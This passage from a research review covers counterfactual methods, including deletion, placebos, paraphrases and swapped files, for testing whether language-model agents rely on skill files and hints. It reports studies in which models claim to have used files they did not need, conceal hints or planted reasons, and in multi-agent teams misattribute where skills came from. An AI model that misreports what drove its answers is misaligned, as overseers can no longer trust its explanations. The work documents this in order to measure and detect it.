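| GPT-4.1-mini | .94 | .95 | +.02 | .09 |
| GPT-5-nano | .86 | .85 | −.01 | .19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.00 | .99 | −.01 | .01 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | .39 | .88 | +.49 | .56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .29 | .81 | +.52 | .56 |

Removing the file changed anywhere from about 1 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers to 56 percent of the answers from both GPT-5.4 models. Nearly all of the changes in the GPT-5.4 models' answers were improvements. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had the same reliance rate, but the file made the smaller model less accurate and the larger one much more accurate.

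Without the file, the two GPT-5.4 models scored below the 50 percent or so expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues checked for formatting problems and found that every answer was readable. GPT-5.4-mini answered "False" to 123 of the 150 true statements and "True" to 91 of the 150 false ones. We would expect this pattern if the model often fell into the traps, but we cannot tell from the answers alone which chain of rules it followed.

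The traps created an unusual number of mistakes for the file to correct, so the largest gains are weak evidence of how much a skill file would help elsewhere. On the mathematics problems, with a correct file called Problem Decomposition, GPT-5.4-nano gained one percentage point instead of 49. Its reliance rate was 20 percent, the highest of the six models that did the mathematics. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, at 7 percent, and no model's accuracy changed by more than three points.

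A model's reliance on a given file can also vary with proof length. With the misleading file, the reliance rates of eleven of the twelve models differed by at least ten percentage points across proof lengths. Even so, most models gained or lost about as much accuracy from the misleading file as from the correct one, though GPT-5-mini was a clear exception.

### Name or content

Deleting a file removes its name, wording and procedure at once. The two swaps separate the name from the procedure. If models respond to the name "Forward Chaining", the effect should disappear when the name changes and remain when only the procedure changes. If they respond to the procedure, the reverse should happen.

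For GPT-5.4-mini, the result was clear. Its accuracy rose by 50 percentage points when the file had the wrong name but the right procedure. It fell by one point when the file had the right name but the wrong procedure. The individual answers show the same pattern in both GPT-5.4 models:

| Condition | GPT-5.4-nano: corrected | GPT-5.4-nano: spoiled | GPT-5.4-mini: corrected | GPT-5.4-mini: spoiled |
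|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 150 | 8 | 169 | 6 |
| Name swap | 136 | 8 | 155 | 4 |
| Content swap | 26 | 6 | 19 | 22 |

Rewording the procedure made little difference, so the models were not responding to a particular form of words either.

Both swaps produce a file whose name does not match its contents, but the gains remained almost intact after the name swap. Confusion from the mismatch alone therefore cannot explain why the content swap removed the gains.

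Hu and colleagues conclude that the procedure accounts for most of a skill's influence. The evidence comes mainly from the three models that gained a lot from the correct file, because the other nine had little gain for a swap to remove. The third of these, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 17 points from the correct file, 16 after the name swap and one after the content swap. However, its reliance rates in the three conditions were 29, 31 and 26 percent. The wrong procedure changed nearly as many of its answers as the right one, but the changes no longer helped on balance. For this model, the procedure affected whether the file was useful much more than whether it changed the answer.

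### Why accuracy hides reliance

With the content-swap file, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 42 answers and spoiled 46, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The same happened with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which corrected 56 and spoiled 67, and GPT-4.1-nano, which corrected 54 and spoiled 63. Someone who saw only the three accuracy scores might reasonably have concluded that the file did almost nothing.

The statistical solution, which compares averages across random groups, cannot alone show how many answers a file changed. Suppose we gave the file to Qwen2.5-7B for a random half of a very large set of puzzles, and it got 48 percent right without the file and 47 percent right with it. The file might have turned 1 percent of the answers from right to wrong and left the rest alone. Or it might have turned every right answer wrong and corrected about 90 percent of the others, changing 95 percent of all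 the answers. Both possibilities fit the two averages. To tell them apart, we need to run the same puzzles with and without the file, which is why BACKTRACE pairs its runs.

A high reliance rate does not necessarily mean that a model made careful use of the file. Qwen2.5-7B gets about half the puzzles right, which is what guessing would achieve. Hu and colleagues warn that when a model is close to guessing, small changes to the prompt may easily tip its answers one way or the other. That sensitivity would explain the nearly equal numbers of corrected and spoiled answers. The answers still depended on the file, but perhaps only as they would have depended on any other addition to the prompt.

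Chance is a less plausible explanation when most of the changes go in one direction. If the file had no effect and only chance separated the two runs, an answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. After the name swap, 155 of GPT-5.4-mini's answers improved and four got worse. The probability of chance alone producing a split at least that uneven is less than one in 10³⁰. After the content swap, 19 of the same model's answers improved and 22 got worse, and the probability of chance alone producing a split at least that uneven is about three in four.

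Comparing behaviour as well as results reveals still more differences. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with a relevant skill file and once without. With the skill, the share of automated tests that the finished code passed rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and for 45 of the tasks it did not change. But when they compared the two traces for each task step by step, they found 696 differences in what the agent did. In 112 cases, for example, the agent with the skill wrote to a file that the other run never touched.

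A skill file ended with a step called "commit and document", and the agent stopped when it reached that step. It passed 80 percent of the tests. Without the skill, it went on to check its work and passed them all.

We cannot credit all 696 differences to the skills, though, because Zhou and colleagues ran each version of each task only once, and two runs of a coding agent can differ even when their inputs are the same. They did not compare pairs of runs without the skill, which would have shown how many differences to expect anyway. They call their results a descriptive contrast, not an estimate of a causal effect. BACKTRACE has less of this problem because it compares a single well-defined answer and uses greedy decoding where it can.

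### The limits of the experiment

Hu and colleagues list several limits of their study. The logic puzzles are synthetic, and although people wrote the mathematics problems, nothing guarantees that solving them requires the procedure in the file. The researchers gave the model each skill as fixed text. In ordinary use, an agent may decide whether to open a skill, and the skill may include programs to run. The researchers leave agents that adapt and work over long periods to future studies.

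They also followed only one decoding path for each problem and condition. For some results, they give uncertainty ranges, calculated by randomly drawing new sets of problems from the original set 10,000 times. These ranges show how much the results might change with different problems, but not if the researchers ran the same problems again.

This leaves some doubt about individual answers. The openly available models ran in the 16-bit format that Yuan and colleagues found to be unstable, although Hu and colleagues kept the software and settings the same for all of a model's runs. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano ran at whatever temperature OpenAI had set. This can hardly have affected the results for GPT-5-mini, because only about 1 percent of its answers changed for any reason when the researchers added the correct file. GPT-5-nano had a reliance rate of 19 percent, and we cannot tell how many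 of the changes came from the file and how many would have appeared between two identical requests.

Using one baseline run for every comparison has a similar drawback. If the run without a file produced an unusual answer by chance, that answer could count as reliance on all six files. But a shared baseline also makes comparisons between files fairer, because a difference between the name swap and the content swap cannot come from different baselines.

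## What traces and self-reports reveal about dependence

The record of one run might help someone guess whether the decision depended on an item, even though it cannot settle the question. If nearly all real agents behaved like the follower, which needs the file it cites, and hardly any behaved like the citer, a citation would be strong evidence of dependence, though not proof. The claim that signals in a run do not predict dependence is therefore a separate, empirical claim, which may be true for some models, tasks and readers and false for others.

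### Four signals compared with deletion

Hu and colleagues tested four ways of predicting, from a single run, whether removing the skill file would change the answer. They used 3,600 runs from twelve models on 300 logic puzzles. By their count, the answer depended on the file in 34 percent of the runs.

Explicit attribution flags a run if the model says afterwards that it used the file. Skill mention flags a run if the reasoning contains the phrase "forward chain". Trace similarity scores how close the reasoning is in meaning to the file and flags roughly the closest half of each model's runs. The LLM judge is a language model that reads the file and the reasoning and decides whether the procedure affected the answer.

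| Signal | Precision | Recall | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit attribution | .32 | .90 | .95 |
| Skill mention | .37 | .08 | .07 |
| Trace similarity | .31 | .45 | .49 |
| LLM judge | .31 | .69 | .76 |

Precision is the share of flagged runs in which the answer depended on the file, and recall is the share of dependent answers that the signal flagged. A recall of .90 does not by itself show that a signal is informative, because flagging every run would give a recall of 1.00. The precision would then be .34, the share of all runs in which the answer depended on the file. Flagging runs at random would give about the same precision, so a signal is informative only if its precision differs from this base rate.

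Bayes' theorem gives the same test in another form:

precision / base rate = recall / share of runs flagged

Both sides equal 1 when the signal flags dependent and independent answers equally often. For explicit attribution, both are about .95. The models claimed to have used the file in about 90 percent of the runs where the answer depended on it and about 98 percent of the runs where it did not. The judge flagged 69 percent of the dependent answers and about 80 percent of the independent ones. Only skill mention had a precision above the base rate, at 37 percent, but it flagged only about 250 runs, and a random selection of that size would reach the same precision fairly often.

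The base rate of .34 does not match the reliance rates that Hu and colleagues list separately for each model. With the correct file, those twelve rates average .29, and none of the other five files gives an average above .30. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but unreadable outputs are a likely cause. The separate rates include only pairs of runs with two readable answers and a valid statement about skill use. The detector test may have kept the other pairs, counting many as changed answers with no claim of use. That would also explain why claimed use averages .99 in the separate results but .95 in the detector test. Without those pairs, the precision of a claim of use and the base rate would both be about .29, so the claim would still provide no information about reliance.

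The failure of four simple signals does not show that every signal would fail. Knowing which model produced the run would do better than any of them. Both GPT-5.4 models depended on the file for 56 percent of the puzzles, so flagging all of their runs and no others would give a precision of .56, though we know this only from deletion tests on those models. A more careful reader might also consider how hard the puzzle was or where the reasoning went wrong. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results to a single run lacking the counterfactual decision. This explains why no signal can give certainty, but not why these four did no better than chance.

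### Stronger readers and better traces

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that a capable reader can do much better than chance. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

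The researchers then gave stronger models a transcript and a description of one edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They did this for 1,294 claims about Gemma. A model's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score .50. GPT-5.5 scored .82, Claude Opus 4.8 scored .81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored .79.

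This task was easier than reading an ordinary log. Karvonen and colleagues told the readers how often the behaviour occurred across 30 responses to the original prompt, which nobody can learn from one run. They also removed borderline cases, counting a claim as true only if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and as false only if it changed it by at most 15. They dropped behaviours with vague causes and balanced the true and false claims. Opus still misjudged about a quarter of the claims, but the experiment refutes any general claim that traces carry no information about dependence.

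The researchers let the readers use three tools that describe what Gemma's activations represent, but none of the tools improved any reader's score. One of them lowered Gemini's score from .79 to .65. That tool's descriptions explicitly linked the edited feature to the behaviour as cause and effect for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

Tool calls can also mislead. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, gave six models cancer cases in which the agent had to open sections of the patient's chart. Turk changed the patient's surgical history and scored, from 0 to 1, whether the recommended treatment changed as expected. All six models made between seven and just over eight calls per case and opened similar sections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged .27 and GPT-5.4 averaged .05, so a log of which sections an agent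 opened would not have revealed the difference. But medical reviewers judged 29 of 49 sampled surgery cases incoherent after the change, so ignoring the new history may sometimes have been reasonable.

How much a trace reveals also depends on training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict the answer without the cue. This raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points on a measure that combines correct detections and false alarms. For more general changes to the question, the predictions became only two points more accurate. The training also did not help with cues that argue against an answer.

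### What agents say they used

Comparing what an agent says with the result of a deletion test gives four possible states:

| | Agent says it used the file | Agent does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the file changes the answer | Faithful use | Silent uptake |
| Removing the file does not change the answer | Performative use | Correct rejection |

The models Hu and colleagues studied said they had used the correct logic file, when given it, for 97 to 100 percent of the puzzles, but their reliance rates ranged from 1 to 56 percent. Of these claims, 99 percent were performative for GPT-5-mini, and 44 percent still were for the two GPT-5.4 models.

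Other files produced the opposite error. Qwen2.5-14B never said it had used the irrelevant file, although removing that file changed 31 percent of its answers. The puzzle about Alex was one of these cases. GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have used the irrelevant file every time, but removing it changed only 10 percent of its answers. A model can also claim use about as often as it depends on a file, but on different puzzles. With the content-swap file, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B claimed use for 30 percent of the puzzles and depended on the file for 32 percent, but it did not mention the file in 64 percent of the cases where its answer depended on it.

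Asking for the answer and the list of skills in a single response made little difference, and the models still claimed to have used the correct file in 98 to 100 percent of cases. Confusion over hard puzzles cannot explain all the claims. On 200 short puzzles without traps, eight models got every answer right with and without the file, yet all eight claimed to have used it on at least some of them.

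But the question was which skills the model had used, not whether its answer would have changed without them. A model can follow a procedure it does not need, so some of the claims labelled performative may be true.

### Teams that lose track of the source

Hu and colleagues also built teams of agents. For the logic puzzles, one agent handled facts, one handled rules and one handled checking, and a fourth combined their work into an answer. Only one specialist received the skill file. The researchers reran the team without the file and compared the two answers. They also asked the team which skills it had used and which agent had supplied them.

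In one puzzle, the team answered "True" when the rule specialist had the Forward Chaining file and "False" when it did not. The team correctly named the rule specialist as the source but listed the skills as "logical reasoning" and "derivation". Hu and colleagues call it laundering when a file changes the decision but the team does not correctly name both the file and its source.

Across 150 puzzles, removing the file changed 33 percent of the Qwen2.5-14B team's answers, and in essentially all of those cases the team failed to identify the file and its source. Eleven of the twelve teams showed some laundering. The exception, the GPT-5-mini team, named the right file and source 71 percent of the time, but its answer depended on the file in only 1 percent of cases. Giving the file to every specialist did not reliably solve the problem.

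Teams that had received no file still named a skill or a source in 59 to 100 percent of the logic runs, and nine of the twelve did so in at least 99 percent. A completed form was therefore no evidence that anyone had supplied a skill. The form's questions about which skills the team had used and who had supplied them may have encouraged the agents to write something.

### The same problem in people

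Psychologists have found that people also misreport the causes of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly.

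Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour from general ideas about what causes such behaviour, not by observing the process that produced it. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that this set an unfair standard. The effect of position appears only when many shoppers' choices are compared, and each shopper saw only one arrangement. Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask when, not whether, people can report accurately on their mental processes. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon partly answered that question in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can reliably report what they are attending to while they work on a task, but that explanations given afterwards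 often involve guesswork.

Smith and Miller's objection also applies to language models. A model that has answered with the file has not also answered without it, so it has no second answer for comparison.

### Hints and planted thoughts

Hint studies ask a model the same question with and without a suggested answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, researchers check whether it mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

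Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint into the model's own reasoning. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 requests, one item nearly always appeared in the answers, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. They then inserted a thought telling the model to leave that item out, giving either a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

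Without a planted thought, the expected item appeared in more than 99 percent of the lists. With one, its frequency fell by between 56 and 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of thought. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item:

| Model | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
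| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the models did not disclose the planted reason, they typically gave another one, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The large gap between the columns suggests that the content of a reason affects whether a model reports it. Qwen3-235B usually disclosed the plausible reason, so it could often report what was in its reasoning, but it rarely disclosed the reason when it was hatred of humans.

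These percentages may be somewhat low. Hao and colleagues counted an admission only if the model both restated the reason and accepted it as its own. They also report follow-up answers for all 30,000 runs with planted thoughts, including runs where there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 had kept the expected item in 26 percent of its lists after an extreme thought and 44 percent after a plausible one.

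### Asking about the missing run

Researchers can ask a model what it would have answered with a different input, rather than what it used, and then run it on that input to check. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model was given either a film's poster or a summary of its plot and named the film's genres. It also predicted which genres it would name if given both.

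Supplying the missing input changed the answer for a median of 70 percent of the films. The median rate of change that the models predicted was below 10 percent on all four tasks in the study. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answers changed more often than the models predicted. In the other two, the answers never changed.

Part of this gap comes from the design. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. The prompt also told models they could repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that remark for two models, the median rate of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10 to 32 percent. But across all the alternative wordings they tried, actual changes still outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons.

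Models can also report dependence that isn't there. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own answers to questions with hints and asked whether removing the hint would change the answer. Qwen3-8B said yes at least 99 percent of the time, whether or not the answer depended on the hint. The larger Qwen3.5-397B rarely said yes. On multiple-choice questions, it said yes for 19 percent of the answers that depended on the hint and 1 percent of those that did not. A yes from the larger model was therefore good evidence of dependence, but a no was weak evidence against it.

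Training on the results of deletion tests improves these predictions. When users stated their own view of a moral dispute, the trained Qwen3-8B correctly identified 82 percent of its answers that depended on that view, and wrongly said that 9 percent of the others did. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a different model on the same kind of data about Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and it predicted that behaviour just as well. The result was the same when they swapped the two models' roles. The improvement therefore need not mean that Qwen3-8B had learned to observe itself.

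Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint, using only explanations of its behaviour before training. The training also changed some of its answers, so those explanations sometimes no longer fit. In those cases, the model's own explanations matched its new behaviour 79 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its ordinary answers close to the originals.

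So training can link a model's explanations to its current behaviour, at least for one known kind of hint. Researchers have not settled whether the model then has any information that a well-trained outsider could not learn. Either way, they had to run the model with and without the hint to check whether its explanations were right.

### When the output gives the answer away

Some outputs are so unlikely without the item that a single run can leave almost no doubt. Let p be the probability that the output occurs with the item, and q the probability that it occurs without it. We have seen the output in a run with the item, and we want the chance that it would have occurred anyway. This is

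P(occurs both with and without the item) / P(occurs with the item).

The output cannot occur in both cases more often than it occurs without the item, so the top of the fraction is at most q. The bottom is p. Therefore:

chance that the output would have occurred anyway ≤ q/p

Suppose a document contains a random six-digit code that appears nowhere else, and an agent with the document reports the code correctly. Without the document, the agent could only guess, so q is one in a million. If agents with the document report the code 95 percent of the time, p is 0.95, and the chance that this agent would have given the same code anyway is at most 0.000001/0.95, or about one in 950,000. A rough estimate of p is enough, because even if p were only 1 percent, the bound would be one in 10,000.

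This also works for an agent at temperature zero. Without the document, the agent would always make the same guess, but the computer chose the code independently of that guess, so the chance of a match is still one in a million.

The bound is much weaker for a True/False answer. Suppose an agent answers "True" 90 percent of the time with a file and 50 percent of the time without it. The chance that it would have given a particular "True" answer even without the file could be as high as 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. If the agent answers "True" at least as often without the file as with it, the bound is 100 percent or more and rules out nothing.

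We can also apply the bound to a whole set of answers. GPT-5.4-mini got 81 percent of the logic puzzles right with the correct file and 29 percent without it. So at most 0.29/0.81, or 36 percent, of its correct answers with the file would also have been correct without it. The paired runs of Hu and colleagues imply the true figure was about 33 percent. GPT-5-mini was right almost every time with or without the file, so its bound is close to 100 percent and therefore useless.

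The value of q always comes from outside the run. In the code example, we have to know that the computer chose the code at random and that the agent had no other way to get it. If the code were 123456, a guess would be much more likely to match. If the agent had stored the code in memory earlier, q could be close to 1. The agent might produce the same trace in all these cases. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, q came from 5,000 runs of each model without a planted thought. Qwen3-8B left out the expected item in 0.4 percent of those runs and in 92 percent of the runs with an extreme thought, so at most about 0.4 percent of the omissions after such a thought would have happened anyway.

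The conclusion also covers only the output that was hard to guess. If an agent reads an invoice, copies a random reference number from it and approves the payment, the number shows that the invoice's text reached the agent's output. But the agent might have approved the payment even if it had not read the invoice.

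## What to put in place of the deleted item

Deleting Forward Chaining from the prompt removes its procedure, but also a heading, a block of formatted text and many tokens. If the file came before the puzzle, every word of the puzzle moves to an earlier position, and a language model's output can depend on position. Any of these changes could alter the answer. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, Zhang (2026) reviews evaluations of tools and skills and notes that a skill's name and description can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. A longer prompt can also change behaviour, even when the agent has the right skill.

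Whether this matters depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to supply the file wants to know what happens with and without it, and the extra length comes with the file. For that purpose, Zhang counts the extra computation a skill brings as part of the treatment, not as a confounder (a separate factor that distorts the comparison). But to learn whether the answer depended on the procedure in the file, we have to separate the procedure from the text's length, layout and position.

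### Conditions for a clean intervention

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward set out conditions that a change must meet to be a fair test of one thing's effect on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses his account as an alternative to Pearl's. Applied to the agent, the conditions are roughly these:

- The experimenter's edit alone settles whether the procedure is in the prompt.
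- The edit affects the answer only through the procedure.
- Nothing that leads the experimenter to make the edit also affects the answer by another route.
- The other causes of the answer stay as they were.

Plain deletion can break all four. The agent may still have the procedure if a copy survives in its memory or in another file. Forbidding the agent to use a skill gives even less control. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) left the skill installed and added an instruction not to open or rely on any skill. The agent might disobey, and the instruction itself could affect its work.

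The reason for the edit matters if, for example, a developer removes the file only from easy puzzles. BACKTRACE avoids this problem by running every puzzle under every condition.

If the two runs take place at different times, things other than the deleted item can change between them. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated a registry that accepts skills only if they raise an agent's pass rate. They gave it skills that had no effect and took the results without the skill from a stored run, made before the model was improved. Every decision rule they tried accepted at least 65 percent of these skills, although the rules aimed for no more than 5 percent.

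It is hardest to ensure that the edit affects the answer only through the procedure, because removing a file always changes the prompt's length and layout too. Medical researchers have a similar problem, since patients may feel better simply because they took a pill. They give the comparison group a placebo, a pill that looks the same but lacks the drug. An experimenter can likewise put something else where the file was:

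| In place of the file | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Would the answer have been different with no file? |
| Filler of the same length | Would it have been different with equally long text that says nothing useful? |
| An irrelevant file | Would it have been different with another complete file? |
| A paraphrase | Would it have been different with the same procedure in other words? |
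| The file with one fact changed | Would it have been different if the file had said something else on this point? |

### Filler of the same length

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) examines how worked examples in a prompt shift a model's internal representations. It argues that separating the effect of the examples from that of a longer prompt requires also testing random text of the same length. This takes only one more pass through the model for each example.

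Filler can show that a deletion test exaggerates dependence. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a model, Qwen3-8B, that reads part of a group conversation, writes out its reasoning, and then decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7 percent of the decisions changed. When they used neutral filler of matching length, 40.3 percent changed, so the first figure may overstate how many decisions depended on the missing half.

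With no reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time, including at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Nearly all the changed decisions also went from silence to speaking. Mendi and Bent conclude that disturbing the format of the reasoning is enough to push the model towards speaking, whatever the reasoning said.

The paper treats the difference of 12.6 percentage points as the contribution of the retained half of the reasoning. This makes sense if the filler replaced all of the reasoning, as one passage indicates. But according to another passage, the filler replaced only the missing half. In that case both versions kept the first half, and the difference would measure the disruption caused by the filler.

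Filler made of sensible text has content of its own. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model read several proposed solutions to a problem before giving its answer. As a placebo, the researchers showed it similarly long solutions to unrelated problems. Its accuracy was 16.4 percentage points lower with the placebo than with no solutions. Of its 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. If the researchers had compared the relevant solutions only with this placebo, they might have overestimated how much those solutions helped, because the placebo itself lowered accuracy.

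### An irrelevant file

An irrelevant file resembles the original more closely than filler does, because it has the same kind of heading and also contains a procedure. In BACKTRACE this file is Problem Formalization. Hu and colleagues compared it with no file, just as they did with the correct one, and it changed a surprising number of answers:

| Model | Changed by correct file | Changed by irrelevant file |
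|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .29 | .44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .29 | .31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | .21 | .25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | .38 | .38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | .33 | .35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | .20 | .17 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | .38 | .37 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .09 | .11 |
| GPT-5-nano | .19 | .19 |
| GPT-5-mini | .01 | .01 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | .56 | .10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .56 | .10 |

For nine of the twelve models, the rates of changed answers with the correct file and with the irrelevant file were within four percentage points of each other. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer more often with the irrelevant file. Only the two GPT-5.4 models changed far more answers with the correct file. But on the mathematics problems, GPT-5.4-nano changed 20 percent of its answers with the correct file and 19 percent with the irrelevant one.

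For most of these models, an unrelated file produced a similar r, the reliance that BACKTRACE measures, so r is not reliance on the file's content.

It is tempting to subtract one rate from the other and call the remainder reliance on content. For Qwen2.5-7B this gives minus 15 percent, which cannot be a share of anything. The subtraction fails because the two files may change the answers to different puzzles. What we want is the share of puzzles on which the two files lead to different answers. With only "True" and "False" available, if both files change an answer, they change it to the same thing. Therefore:

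share that differ = r(correct) + r(irrelevant) − 2 × (share that both files change)

This share must lie between the difference of the two rates and their sum. It must also be at least as large as the difference in accuracy, because accuracy can differ only if the answers do. GPT-5.4-mini got 81 percent of the puzzles right with the correct file and 28 percent with the irrelevant one, so between 53 and 66 percent of its answers depended on having Forward Chaining rather than Problem Formalization. For Qwen2.5-7B the range is 15 to 73 percent, which is too wide to be informative. An experimenter can find the exact figure by comparing the two answers to each puzzle.

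Two files can also change answers at similar rates but have different effects. Qwen2.5-14B changed about as many answers with either file, but its accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with the correct one, so at least 16 percent of its answers depended on which file it had.

The irrelevant file is a complete, sensible document that states a purpose, a procedure, some forbidden shortcuts and an output format. Any of these could help or hinder a model with a logic puzzle, so the file is not a pure placebo. Depending on the model, accuracy with this file ranged from ten points lower to five points higher than with no file, although unreadable answers may account for some of the losses.

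Chettupalli and Dingari found a clear case of a placebo having its own effect. They tested a published skill for writing in Associated Press style. Their placebo was about as long as the skill and gave general advice on news writing, but stated none of the graded rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed nine of 44 tests with the placebo and one without it. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL passed eight of 68 with it and none without it. The researchers suspect that the advice led both models to apply newspaper conventions they had learned in training.

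Most of their other placebos made little or no difference. For example, Haiku passed 12 of 209 tests with a placebo for a task of reading access logs, and 11 without it. An experimenter therefore has to compare a placebo with no file before relying on it, as BACKTRACE does.

### A paraphrase

A paraphrase keeps the procedure but changes the words. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the exact wording. If the answer changes, the wording may have mattered, the paraphrase may have accidentally altered the procedure, or the answer may be one that almost any edit would change.

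Agents can be quite sensitive to wording. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) edited 1,530 questions. Some edits reworded the content by paraphrasing the question or substituting synonyms. Others changed the presentation by reordering sentences, altering the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. The researchers then counted how often the agent's answer differed from its original answer.

When edits were of similar size, rewording changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, task and agent design. Zhang and Guo call the rewordings "meaning-bearing", but they intended every edit to leave the correct answer unchanged, so the experiment does not show how agents respond when the meaning changes.

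The size of the difference is uncertain. Leaving out the Qwen models reduced it to 11.10 points, and it averaged only about one point in the six main tests of a model held back for checking. A second AI judge reviewed 1,486 of the first judge's decisions, and by its verdicts rewording changed more answers in only 20 of 36 combinations.

This sensitivity confounds deletion tests. If rewording a file changes an agent's answers about as often as deleting it, the deletion results are poor evidence that the procedure mattered. We can rule this out for GPT-5.4-mini, because most of its gain remained when the file was paraphrased but disappeared when an irrelevant file replaced it.

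### One fact changed

Changing a single fact in the file disturbs the prompt least and tests whether the answer depends on that fact. BACKTRACE's misleading file, which adds permission to apply rules backwards, comes close to this.

Comparing a correct file with a misleading one can reveal dependence that deletion misses. Deleting the correct file changed almost none of GPT-5-mini's answers, so the model did not need it to solve the puzzles. But the model got 99 percent of the puzzles right with the correct file and 81 percent with the misleading one, so at least 18 percent of its answers depended on which of the two files it had.

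A changed fact also lets the experimenter predict the new answer. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models a choice of six actions and a record that determined which one was correct. GPT-5.4-mini chose correctly every time. When Jia substituted the record from a different case, the model chose the action that matched the new record 95.8 percent of the time. General confusion would not produce such a specific change. But the record contained the code for the action, so the model could succeed by copying it. The result shows that the method can detect strong dependence, but it doesn't show that agents respond equally well to facts whose consequences they have to work out.

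The new fact also has to fit the rest of the prompt, unlike many of the altered surgical histories in Turk's cancer cases.

### Are edited prompts too strange to be informative?

Some critics object that a prompt with a piece missing is unlike anything in a model's training data. The model's answer might then reflect how it handles strange text rather than what the missing piece contributed to the original answer.

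This objection has little force when the experimenter removes an entire skill file, because a puzzle with no file attached is an ordinary prompt. It has more force if the instructions still refer to "the procedure below", or if the experimenter cuts one sentence from the middle of an argument. Mendi and Bent, for example, forced Qwen3-8B to stop reasoning halfway through and announce a decision, which a model rarely does. Many of its decisions moved towards what it did with no reasoning at all. Meaningless filler may make the problem worse, since it can be less like ordinary text than a gap.

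One option is to use replacements that could plausibly have appeared in the prompt, as Jia did by taking a record from another case. But a realistic replacement brings its own information. *PsyAgent* (2026) tested whether a personality profile affected a model's answers by substituting material from a mismatched profile. The two prompts averaged 514.27 and 513.92 tokens, so length alone could not explain the results, but the researchers warn that the substitute may have contradicted other parts of the prompt. The test therefore could not isolate the effect of removing the original profile.

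The experimenter can also average over several replacements, so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one. If the answer changes with each of ten irrelevant files, a quirk of one file cannot be the reason. If it changes with only three, the experimenter can report three in ten, which is clearer than saying that the answer depended on the deleted file "rather than some other file". But averaging does not remove a fault that all the replacements share. For example, all ten files might distract the model because they are off-topic.

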